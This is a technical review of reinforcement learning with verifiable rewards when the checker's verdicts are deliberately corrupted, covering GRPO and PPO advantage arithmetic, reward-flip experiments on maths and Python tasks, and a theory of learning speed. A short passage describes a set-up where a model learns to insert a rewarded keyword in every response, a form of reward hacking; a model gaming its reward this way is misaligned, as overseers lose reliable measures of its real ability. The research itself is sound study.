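# Reinforcement learning with deliberately corrupted verifiable rewards

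## How verifiable rewards train a model, and the ways to corrupt them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers marked right more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics, where the program compares a final answer with an answer key, and for code, where it runs tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, introduced the name. An earlier method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores answers with a second neural network trained on human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In the best-known early success, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero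 using only rule-based rewards for correctness and format (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This training depends on a checker, and checkers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives error rates for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. To find out how such mistakes affect the trained model, some researchers introduce them on purpose. They take a checker they trust, falsify some of its verdicts in a known way, train a model on the result, and then grade that model with the true verdicts. The predictions for these experiments, and most of the disputes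 about them, depend on the arithmetic of a single training step.

### One training step

For each question, the current model samples a group of G responses. The checker gives each response a reward, usually 1 or 0. The algorithm turns these rewards into advantages, numbers that determine how strongly the update to the model's parameters raises or lowers the probability of each response. Each training step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 32 questions, with 16 responses to each.

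Most of the experiments in this field compute the advantages by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If three of eight responses to a question are correct, and rewards are 0 or 1, the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation for k correct responses out of G is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √15/8, or about 0.484. Each correct response therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the total positive weight the update puts on the correct responses equals in size the total negative weight it puts on the wrong ones.

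Now let the checker make a mistake. Because every advantage depends on the group's mean and standard deviation, one false verdict changes all eight.

| Rewards in the group | Advantage of the other correct responses | Advantage of the other wrong responses | Advantage of the misjudged response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct, no error | +1.29 | −0.77 | none misjudged |
| Three correct, one wrong response rewarded | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 (should be −0.77) |
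| Three correct, one correct response refused | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 (should be +1.29) |
| None correct, one wrong response rewarded | none | −0.38 | +2.65 (should be 0) |

The last row matters most. When all eight responses are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group produces no update. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimated from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. A single false verdict in a unanimous group creates an update that should not exist, and gives the misjudged response the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. If each reward flips independently with probability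 10%, about 57% of unanimous groups of eight stop being unanimous, and their updates come entirely from false verdicts.

The update points from the average wrong response towards the average correct one, and Bay and Yearick also worked out that its coefficient is exactly the group's standard deviation, which is 0.50 for an even split and 0.33 when one response in eight succeeds. Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. This makes the coefficient the square of the standard deviation, or 0.25 and 0.11 in the same cases. Relative to an even split, GRPO therefore gives a rare success more weight than Dr. GRPO does. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats this extra weight on very hard and very easy questions as a bias and removes it. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by response length, which in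 GRPO softens the penalty on long wrong answers. DAPO, another method, keeps the division by the standard deviation but discards unanimous groups and samples others instead.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

GRPO is a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and subtracts that prediction from the reward. GRPO subtracts the group mean instead. The critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, and *DeepSeekMath* dropped it to save memory and computation.

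GRPO kept PPO's clipping rule. A training run often makes several updates from one batch of responses, so the model drifts away from the version that wrote them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limited the drift by tracking a ratio for each token, or word piece: its probability under the current model divided by its probability when the response was sampled. The quantity to maximize is

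min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where clip holds the ratio inside the stated interval. With ε = 0.2, the best of the three values they tried, a token in a response with a positive advantage has no further incentive to grow once its probability is up by 20%. In a response with a negative advantage, the push stops after a fall of 20%. A token that has moved in the wrong direction stays unclipped, so the update can still pull it back.

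Two features of the clipping rule matter for corrupted rewards. First, the limit is relative, so on one batch a token at probability 0.50 can rise to about 0.60, but a token at 0.010 can rise only to about 0.012. Some researchers attribute the gains from random rewards to this asymmetry. Second, the rule has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every ratio equals 1. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. DeepSeek-R1-Zero split each batch of 8,192 responses into 16 parts and updated on them in turn, so the ratios could move away from 1 after the first update. Even with several updates per batch, a large ε can make clipping rare. For the first reinforcement-learning stage of its final model, DeepSeek-AI set ε to 10, which allows a token's probability to grow elevenfold. Two experiments that both report "GRPO with clipping" may therefore differ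 considerably in how much clipping occurred.

The KL penalty keeps the model near a starting point throughout the run. It subtracts from the objective β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04, DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 0.001 and replaced the reference every 400 steps, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* set β to zero. It argued that the penalty exists to keep the model among the kinds of responses on which a learned reward network is accurate, and that a rule-based checker has no such limits. This argument is reasonable for a correct checker but much weaker for a corrupted one, whose reward may be wrong anywhere. The penalty also has a drawback under noise, because when errors weaken the pull of the reward, a fixed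 pull back towards the reference has relatively more influence.

### How much a faulty reward says about correctness

A false positive is a reward for a wrong response, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that get one. A false negative is a refusal to reward a correct response, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that meet it. Suppose that these rates depend on nothing except whether the response is correct. A wrong response, with true reward 0, then earns an observed reward of 1 with probability FPR. A correct response, with true reward 1, earns it with probability 1 − FNR. One line passes through both points:

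E[observed reward | true reward] = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × true reward.

The expected corrupted reward is FPR + J × true reward, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR is Youden's index. Subtracting the group mean cancels the FPR term, which is the same for every response, and leaves the true signal multiplied by J. This scaling is exact for Dr. GRPO. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds another factor because the corrupted rewards have a different spread from the true ones.

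Symmetric flips are the simplest case. If 40% of rewards flip in both directions, a correct response gets a reward 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, so J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. In the group with three correct responses, the expected Dr. GRPO advantage falls from 0.625 to 0.125 for a correct response and shrinks from −0.375 to −0.075 for a wrong one. The expected signal is a fifth of its former size, but the random scatter of the rewards has not shrunk. At 50% flips, J = 0 and the expected signal disappears, because correct and wrong responses get rewards equally often. Above 50%, J is negative and the reward favours wrong answers. On MATH-500, the same formula gives a J of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and about 0.50 for the language model. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) base a theory of how fast a model learns, and in which direction, on J alone.

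J is an average, however, and two corruptions with the same J can hand the algorithm very different groups.

### Kinds of corruption

| Corruption | What the researchers do | Are the errors independent within a group? | Can the model learn to produce them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-wise flip | Reverse each response's reward with a fixed probability | Yes | No; nothing in the response affects the flip |
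| Question-wise flip | Reverse the rewards of all responses to a question together | No; all G rewards flip or none do | No, unless the same questions stay reversed whenever they return; then it can learn wrong answers to those questions |
| Random reward | Draw every reward by chance, whatever the response | Yes | No |
| Wrong answer key | Replace the reference answer with an incorrect one | No; every response with the keyed error gets a reward and every correct one is refused | Yes, one question at a time |
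| Reward for an unrelated feature | Reward a keyword, a format or the like | No; responses that share the feature share the error | Yes, and one habit can work on every question |

Response-wise and question-wise flips at the same rate have the same FPR, FNR and J, but Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, showed why they still differ. Reversing a whole group turns every reward r into 1 − r, which keeps the standard deviation the same and changes the sign of every advantage. In the group of eight, the correct responses get −1.29 and the wrong ones +0.77. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, even with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, though clipping can change this result. At p = 10%, nine in ten groups are unchanged. Response-wise flips at 10% leave only 43% of groups of eight free of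 error, and each corrupted group has its own mean and standard deviation. A unanimous group stays unanimous under a question-wise flip, so these flips never cause the spurious updates described above.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a random reward as a fair coin toss that ignores both question and response. In a single step, this is the same as response-wise flipping at 50%. The expected advantage of each response is zero, but by a formula from the same paper, the average size of an advantage in a group of eight is about 0.93, compared with 0.97 in the clean group with three correct. The model therefore still gets updates of roughly the usual strength on almost every question, but they have no consistent direction until something else in the algorithm supplies one.

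An arbitrary wrong answer key would seldom match any of the model's responses, so all eight responses in a group would usually get zero reward and produce no update. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) therefore sampled 96 responses to each question chosen for corruption and made the most frequent incorrect answer the new key. Suppose three of the eight responses are correct, three give the wrong answer that is now the key, and two give other wrong answers. The checker rejects all three correct responses and rewards three of the five wrong ones. On that question, FNR is 1, FPR is 0.6 and J is −0.6, even if the averages over the whole training set are different.

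J assumes fixed error rates, but when the reward favors an unrelated feature, those rates can change during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if, given whether the response is correct, it does not depend on the question or the response, and systematic if it does. In one of their set-ups, a normal checker also accepts any response containing a chosen keyword. FPR starts as the share of wrong responses that contain the keyword. If training leads the model to use the keyword in every response, FPR rises to 1, J falls from near 1 to 0, and all responses in each group receive the same reward. Measuring the error rate only before training would not reveal this change.

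### Why corrupt a reward on purpose

Real checkers make plenty of errors, but nobody controls the error rate. Measuring it requires a better checker, and anyone who had one would normally train with it. Swapping one real checker for another does not isolate the effect of the error rate either. Plesner and colleagues trained one model against two language-model judges of different sizes and noted that the judges' errors differed in structure as well as number. The rate also shifts during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker whose share of wrong answers rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers grew stronger.

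Injected errors avoid these problems. Researchers choose the error, keep the model, questions and algorithm the same, and can still use the clean checker to measure the effects. Egashira and colleagues picked sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 because a program can check them easily and exactly, and because clean training improves the model enough for a loss to show. They then tracked both the false verdicts and the true accuracy on the 256 responses in each training step. Injected errors are less realistic, though. Plesner and colleagues redraw their flips each time a question is repeated, so their flip experiments cannot measure the effect of a checker that rejects the same correct answer every time.

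## Flipping a fixed share of the rewards

The simplest way to corrupt a reward is to flip it with a fixed probability. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this to a model learning mathematics in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* and found that it still learned well with 40% of its rewards flipped.

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. At each step, the model wrote four responses to each of 128 questions drawn from a set of 57,000. A rule-based checker graded the responses, and the researchers then reversed all four rewards for a question with probability p. They tested values of p from 0 to 50% in ten-point increments. They trained with PPO without a KL penalty, updating only the critic for the first 20 steps. Their plots cover 150 steps, or at most 19,200 questions, so the model never saw a question twice and could not memorize a reversed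 reward.

With clean rewards, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. Flipping less than 40% of the rewards gave results close to the clean run, and flipping 40% gave a peak of 72.02%. Training failed at 50%. Scores on AIME 2024 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, followed the same pattern but fluctuated more, and the run with 20% flips peaked above the clean run.

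Qwen2.5-3B also came close to its clean score with 40% of the rewards flipped, though it converged more slowly than the 7B model. Llama-3.1-8B learned much less than the Qwen models even from clean rewards, and with 30% flipped, its MATH-500 accuracy fell to zero.

Training succeeded with 40% of the rewards flipped, even though only about 7% of the rewarded responses were correct at the start. About 5% of all responses were correct then, and 60% of those were rewarded, along with 40% of the wrong ones. Lv and colleagues concluded that responses with wrong answers must often contain reasoning worth rewarding. In support, they showed that the 7B model reached a peak of 70.21% when it was rewarded for stock phrases such as "we know that", with no check of the answer.

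### The slowdown that the arithmetic predicts

Training also works below 50% for a simpler reason. In a method that subtracts the group mean, question-wise flips with probability p multiply the expected update by 1 − 2p. At 40%, the expected update is a fifth of its clean size but still points in the same direction.

PPO subtracts the critic's prediction instead, so a flip does not exactly reverse each advantage. Once the critic has adjusted to the noise, though, the average advantage shrinks by the same factor. Suppose a response has a 37.5% chance of being correct. With 40% flips, its expected reward, which the critic learns to predict, is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.475. A correct response gets an advantage of +0.525 if its reward is not flipped and −0.475 if it is. The average is 0.6 × 0.525 − 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.125, which is again 0.2 times the clean value of 0.625.

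This calculation assumes nothing about the quality of wrong answers, and it predicts the failure at 50%, where the expected update is zero. It also reveals a gap in Lv and colleagues' explanation. A reasoning habit that appears equally often in right and wrong responses gets no net reinforcement from a clean or flipped reward, because subtracting the predicted reward cancels the effect. The phrase reward reinforces such habits directly, but a flipped correctness reward does not. Sound reasoning in wrong answers could still limit the damage from each mistaken reward, because the update would strengthen mostly useful reasoning.

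The arithmetic does not readily explain how fast the model learned with 40% of rewards flipped. After the 20 steps for the critic, 130 steps of training remained. If learning were five times slower at 40% flips, those 130 steps would have been equivalent to 26 clean ones. Yet the peak was less than four points below the clean peak, and Lv and colleagues describe convergence at 40% as rapid.

### The same flips on programming problems

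Plesner and colleagues ran a similar experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with unit tests. They trained mainly Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, using GRPO with clipping, no KL penalty and 16 responses per question. In the first version of their paper, question-wise flips of up to 15% left the best validation score within two points of the clean run's. The revised version expanded the Qwen3 8B experiment to 37 runs, with three to six random seeds at each flip rate, and added scores at fixed training steps. The table gives the average validation reward, scored by the true unit tests.

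| Rewards flipped, by question | Best score up to step 259 | Average of steps 239 and 259 | Late difference from clean, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | 0.890 | none |
| 10% | 0.891 | 0.884 | −0.6 |
| 20% | 0.893 | 0.884 | −0.6 |
| 30% | 0.880 | 0.870 | −2.0 |
| 40% | 0.817 | 0.806 | −8.4 |
| 50% | 0.599 | 0.355 | −53.5 |

The loss is small up to 30% flips and then grows quickly. These averages are uncertain, though. At 20% flips, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. In the first version, the 4B model scored higher than the 8B model at 40% flips (0.804 against 0.769), but extra seeds raised the 8B average to about 0.817 and overturned that finding. Lv and colleagues give a single peak for each rate, so small differences between their curves deserve little weight.

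At 50% flips, the four runs ended with an average of 0.347 and a standard deviation of 0.371. Some must have kept much of their ability while others lost most of it, which is what one would expect from updates with no consistent direction. Plesner and colleagues worked out the small part of the update that does remain. Inside the clipping range, a reward and its reversal cancel exactly. Outside it, the clipping rule caps what a token can gain from moving further but does not cap what it can lose, so the two no longer cancel. The expected objective for a token is

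(1 − 2p) × clean objective − p × |A| × D,

where |A| is the size of the advantage and D is how far the token's probability ratio lies outside the clipping range. At 50%, only the second term is left. It pulls tokens that have moved too far back towards the range and carries no information about correctness.

Both experiments chose which questions to flip at random. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) flipped rewards only on a random subset of hard questions, and Qwen3-4B-Base's results fell. Errors on hard questions are especially harmful in GRPO. If one response in eight is correct, its clean advantage is +2.65. Flipping the group's rewards changes that to −2.65, which pushes the model most strongly away from its only correct response.

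### Why the slowdown looked small

One possible explanation is that Lv and colleagues compared peak scores, which favour a run that rises and then falls. The MBPP results suggest that this matters little when 40% of rewards are flipped, because the best score is only about one point above the late average, almost the same gap as in the clean runs. At 50%, the gap is 24 points. Reporting peaks can therefore hide a breakdown, but it probably did not produce the 72%.

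The optimizer is a better candidate. This kind of training usually uses Adam, as Plesner and colleagues did. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient, so if noise shrank every gradient to a fifth of its size, Adam would cancel the shrinkage completely. Flips instead reverse the contributions of some questions and leave the others unchanged, so how much Adam can restore depends on how closely the gradients from different questions align.

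If all 128 questions in a batch push a parameter the same way with equal force, 40% flips reduce the average push to 0.20 of its clean value and its typical size to 0.22, so Adam's average step is still about 92% of the clean one. If the questions disagree so much that the scatter of the batch average is as large as the average itself even with clean rewards, the step falls to about 28% of the clean one. These figures follow from Adam's rule under simple assumptions (one update per batch, steady gradients), and nobody has measured these quantities in the runs of Lv and colleagues.

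So a slowdown should be mild for habits that help on almost every question, such as finishing within the length limit and putting the answer in the box where the checker looks for it. A model that starts at 5% and reaches 70% on a reward for phrases alone evidently had a lot to gain without learning any new mathematics. If the same habit helps on all 128 questions, the unflipped questions outnumber the flipped ones in about 99% of batches at 40% flips. The majority is less secure early in training. At 5% accuracy, only about 24 of the 128 questions yield a correct response in four tries, and the unflipped ones outnumber the flipped ones in nearly four out of five batches. That is still enough for steady progress, but the advantage disappears at 50% flips.

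This account fits the high score at 40%, the failure at 50% and the quick start, but it remains an inference. Testing it would require scoring the complete, properly formatted responses separately. Plesner and colleagues did not do this either, and they acknowledge the same ambiguity. Many of their models' early responses reached the length limit before giving an answer, and responses became shorter during training. The researchers also penalized responses without code and never flipped that penalty, so their models kept an uncorrupted incentive to present an answer even at high noise.

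The larger loss on MBPP at 40% flips is consistent with slower learning. At a fifth of the speed, 259 steps would be equivalent to about 52 steps with clean rewards, and some runs were still improving after step 259.

### Llama's collapse

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to zero with 30% of rewards flipped. J is 0.4 at that noise level, which, as Gupta and Joshi point out, should only slow learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weak reasoning ability. They add that such a model is of limited practical interest at any noise level, but this does not explain how noise reduced accuracy to zero.

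A likely mechanism involves the critic. Unlike GRPO, PPO makes an update even when all four responses to a question are wrong. If their rewards flip to 1, all four get a positive advantage, because the critic predicted a lower reward. A weak model gets all four responses wrong on many questions, so it gets little useful signal from its few successes and many random updates from the rest. Without a KL penalty, nothing keeps it near its starting point. The fall to zero suggests that these updates damaged the model's ability to produce a readable answer, since a model that had merely failed to learn would have stayed near its initial score.

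No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but one result is consistent with it. Plesner and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on MBPP. Its best score was 0.658 with clean rewards and between 0.643 (at a 20% flip rate) and 0.678 with flips. They ran each noisy setting only once, and scores later fell well below their peaks with and without noise. Still, the model did not collapse, so the training method or the task probably contributed to its failure in the other experiment.

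### Flipping responses one at a time

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they thought that flipping them for single responses would hardly count as noise. They argued that if the model writes several correct responses and the checker rewards only some of them, the reward becomes sparser, which can slow convergence but has little effect on the final score. They did not test this. Their example also omits the wrong responses that get rewarded when single responses are flipped.

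Plesner and colleagues did test it. Response-wise flips at 10% cost 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than question-wise flips cost at 30%.

| | Lv and colleagues | Plesner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mathematics | Python exercises, with a smaller check on science questions |
| What the algorithm subtracts from the reward | The critic's prediction | The group mean, then divides by the standard deviation |
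| Responses per question | 4 | 16 |
| Question-wise flips | 40%: peak 3.8 points below clean | 30%: about 2 points below clean; 40%: about 8 |
| Response-wise flips | No experiment | 10%: 3.0 to 4.7 points below clean |

Both kinds of flip have the same J, so the difference must come from how the errors fall within groups. With 16 responses per question, response-wise flips at 10% leave only 19% of groups free of error. The damage should be worst late in training, when the model solves many exercises every time. If one of the 16 rewards in an all-correct group flips to 0, the other fifteen programs get an advantage of about +0.25 each, while the program with the flipped reward gets nearly −4, which pushes the model strongly away from a working solution.

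A critic mostly removes this problem, because one false verdict does not change the advantages of the other responses. Each response is equally likely to be flipped under either scheme. The only difference is that question-wise flips affect four responses at once, which can increase scatter but not reduce it. Response-wise flips should therefore do no more harm than question-wise flips in the set-up of Lv and colleagues. Their claim may well be true of PPO, but it does not hold for noisy rewards in general. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of flip under both algorithms, which would settle whether the critic makes the difference.

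Other experiments also found lasting losses. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) flipped each response's reward independently and reported losses that, by Gupta and Joshi's count, ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model and the noise. Those runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the training method accounts for part of the losses. In Rad and colleagues' theory, noise with a positive J changes the speed of learning but not the final result, which suggests that more computation could make up for the noise. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by injecting false positives and false negatives while training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Sampling many more responses per question did not close the gap in accuracy.

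The errors of real checkers fall between response-wise and question-wise flips. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, compared with 0 for response-wise flips and 1 for question-wise flips. The correlation was close to 0 for answers with units written as text and 0.69 for answers with square roots, whose notation a checker may misread every time. Some of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between questions, which Xin did not separate out.

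Real errors differ from random flips in more than their correlation within a group. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that read a program and predicted whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge that was about 85% accurate, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge it reached only 0.704, well below the 0.817 it reached when 40% of questions had their rewards reversed at random. Each judge had a single training run, but the gap is large. Both judges recognized more than 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted many more wrong ones. The model trained with the smaller judge also received more reward from it than the other model received from the larger judge, but did worse on the real tests.

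## Training as the reward loses its information

In the flip experiments, training mostly worked at 40% flips and failed at 50%, where J reaches zero. Rad and colleagues derived an equation for what happens on either side of that point, then trained models with J ranging from 1 down to slightly below zero. Their basic equation describes training on a single question and treats each response as either right or wrong.

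### Deriving the equation

Let p be the probability that a response is wrong. Language models compute probabilities from unbounded scores called logits. Because a response is either right or wrong, one logit z is enough to determine p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so raising z makes a wrong response more likely.

Each sampled response moves z by its advantage times the slope of its log-probability with respect to z. That slope is 1 − p for a wrong response and −p for a correct one. Wrong responses occur with probability p and correct ones with probability 1 − p, so the average change in z is proportional to

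p(1 − p) × A_wrong − (1 − p)p × A_correct = −p(1 − p) × (A_correct − A_wrong).

The next step is to find the gap between the two average advantages. A correct response earns an average reward of 1 − FNR and a wrong one earns FPR, so the average over all responses is q = 1 − FNR − Jp. Rewards are 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)). Subtracting q and dividing by σ(p), as GRPO does, gives

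A_correct = Jp/σ(p) and A_wrong = −J(1 − p)/σ(p),

and the gap between them is J/σ(p).

Finally, a small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. This adds a second factor of p(1 − p), and with learning rate η the result is

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ(p)) × p²(1 − p)²,

where t counts training steps. The equation describes the average path for small steps and ignores the scatter that comes from sampling only a few responses. It also ignores clipping, because small steps keep the probability ratios inside the clipping range.

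### Learning, drift and reversal

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the model learns, while if J is negative, p rises towards 1 and the model loses abilities it had. At J = 0 the average change in p is zero, but p still wanders in individual runs. Rad and colleagues compare this wandering to genetic drift in a small population. The wandering shrinks with the square root of the number of responses per question.

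Speed also depends on the difficulty of the question. With clean rewards, it is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, which peaks when the model is right half the time. On a question it solves 1% of the time, the model improves at less than a hundredth of the peak speed. At p = 0 the speed is zero because there is no correct response to reinforce. False positives still cause updates on such a question, but they only move probability from one wrong answer to another.

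A language model rarely gives a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice "never solved" means never solved during the run. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026), the small open model OLMo-2-1B solved 0.08% of GSM8K problems with one prompt. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight contain no correct response, and a run of 6,400 groups would produce about 40 with any signal. With a second prompt, the model solved 0.23%, and Hou trained two runs from there. After 80 steps, one had reached 8.9% and the other 1.3%, so the few early successes made a large difference.

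In the first run, the model also improved by learning to put its answers in the expected format, which helps on every question. The equation cannot represent this because it treats each question separately. Training on some questions may also enable the model to solve others that it never solved at first.

### How much longer noisy training takes

Since J multiplies the speed, the time needed to reach a given accuracy should grow roughly as 1/J. Rad and colleagues give the example of J = 0.5, which doubles the number of steps. (Their printed formula for the ratio of noisy to clean speed has 1/J where the equation implies J, but the example has the right direction.)

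The rule is only approximate because noise also changes σ(p). Suppose correct and incorrect answers each have a 25% chance of having their reward flipped, so that J = 0.5. Integrating the equation shows that going from 20% to 80% accuracy takes 2.1 times as long as with clean rewards, close to the rule's factor of 2, but going from 80% to 99% takes 5.4 times as long. When a model is nearly always right, clean rewards hardly vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation amplifies the rare failures. Flips keep the standard deviation above 0.43, which removes most of that amplification. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, training takes exactly 1/J times as long at every accuracy.

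GRPO does not remove the slowdown, although Hou argues that it does because its advantages do not change when every reward in a group is multiplied by a positive constant and shifted. Flips rescale only the expected reward. The actual rewards are still 0 or 1, and their standard deviation does not shrink with J. At 20% accuracy with 10% flips, the advantage gap falls from 2.50 to 1.82, or 73% of its clean value. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes the reduction slightly larger than J = 0.8 alone would suggest.

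Hou's measurements show small losses. At a 10% flip rate, two runs reached 91% and 106% of the clean run's gain after 80 steps. At a 30% flip rate, where J is 0.4, two runs reached 61% and 83% at step 60. The Adam optimizer, which Hou also credits, could restore some of the lost speed, as it may have done in Lv and colleagues' runs. The learning curve also flattens, so a run at half speed can still have most of the gain once the clean run has slowed.

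### When there are several ways to be right

Most questions have more than one correct solution and many possible mistakes. Rad and colleagues therefore extended the model to several types of correct and incorrect response, each with its own logit. The checker treats all correct types alike, yet they do not keep their shares. If y_i is the share of correct responses that belong to type i, then

dy_i/dt = η × (J/σ(p)) × p(1 − p) × y_i × (y_i − Σ y_j²).

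A type grows only if its share exceeds the sum of the squared shares. Suppose three methods are always correct and have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The sum of squares is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the first method grows and the other two shrink. The model samples the common method more often, which reinforces its logit more, and the same rise in a logit changes a common type's probability more. If J stays positive, the method that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the rest.

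Among wrong types, by contrast, the most common mistake shrinks fastest and the remaining errors even out. If J is negative, both patterns reverse, so the model concentrates on a single mistake while its correct methods even out. The total probability of a wrong response still follows the earlier equation, multiplied by a positive factor that depends on how concentrated the types are. Having several types therefore affects how fast this probability changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

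Noise does not preserve variety, either. The same factor, J/σ(p), multiplies the equations for accuracy and for the shares, so a noisy run with positive J passes through the same states as a clean run, but later. If two correct methods start with shares of 60% and 40% and there is one type of mistake, raising accuracy from 20% to 99% changes the shares to about 89% and 11% at any noise level with positive J.

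Rad and colleagues connect this result to earlier findings that RLVR can raise pass@1 while reducing the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Their experiments report only pass@1, so they do not test this connection. The prediction also depends on the update rule. Rad and colleagues note that under a natural gradient, which rescales each step to account for how the probabilities respond to parameter changes, the shares would stay constant on average and change only through sampling noise. Neither case describes a real network, because its solution types share parameters.

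### The test on Python problems

To test the main prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for two passes through the data, or 1,410 steps. They used GRPO with eight responses per question, clipping at 0.2 and no KL penalty. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped the verdict on each response independently, with separate probabilities for correct and wrong programs. They repeated each setting five times and measured pass@1 on 594 other problems, scoring the model's most likely program for each problem with the true tests.

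The last column of the table shows what the two-outcome equation would predict if all problems were equally hard, with η chosen to match the clean run.

| J | FPR | FNR | Final pass@1 | Change from the untrained model, in points | Pass@1 from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 20.8% (fitted) |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 16.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 12.8% |
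| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 | 12.4% |

The change is in the predicted direction in every row, and two settings with J = 0.3 also ended in between, at 16.0% and 14.6%. The gain at J = 0 is about four problems out of 594, which fits the prediction of no systematic learning, though some other models gain far more from rewards that carry no information.

The collapse is much larger than the equation predicts. At J = −0.1, the model should unlearn at no more than about a tenth of the speed at which it learns from clean rewards, so it should have lost less than half a point in 1,410 steps. Instead, it lost nearly all its accuracy and ended up solving about one problem out of 594. Differences in difficulty between problems make the prediction crude, but they could hardly account for a loss about thirty times larger than predicted.

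Rad and colleagues suggest that responses may have grown longer as the model got worse. Their software gives zero reward to any response that reaches the 4,000-token limit, so longer responses could add false negatives and lower J further. Another possible cause is that failure generalizes more easily than success. A correct program has to fit its problem, but one bad habit, such as writing code that does not run, fails the tests for every problem. Once a slightly negative J begins to favour such a habit, updates from all the questions reinforce it. Nobody has checked which of these happened, but the lengths and error messages of the failed programs would help to tell them apart.

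### Does noise change the end point?

Rad and colleagues claim that noise with a positive J affects "rate, not fate", meaning that it changes only the speed of learning. In their equation, p can settle only at 0 or 1, so any positive J eventually brings the model to 100% accuracy on every question it can solve at all.

Real training stops improving long before that. Limited data, model size and a loss of variety in the model's responses can all hold it back, and the equation includes none of these limits. The derivation therefore cannot show that noisy and clean runs level off at the same accuracy when that accuracy is below 100%.

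The Python experiment cannot establish it either. The noisy runs were still behind when training ended after two passes through the data, and Rad and colleagues take no position on the level they would eventually reach. By the 1/J rule, the run with J = 0.7 would need about 2,000 steps to match the clean run at step 1,410. Extending it that far would test the predicted speed, but testing the end point would require training both runs until neither improved.

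The best support for the claim comes from Egashira and colleagues, who trained models on arithmetic problems and used each problem only once. Moderate random errors delayed learning, but the models ended close to the clean result. However, Gupta and Joshi report in their summary of these runs that the OLMo model ended lower when the checker rejected 50% of correct answers. J was still 0.5 there, so the equation predicts a delay but no permanent loss. A run of fixed length could end lower because it needed more time.

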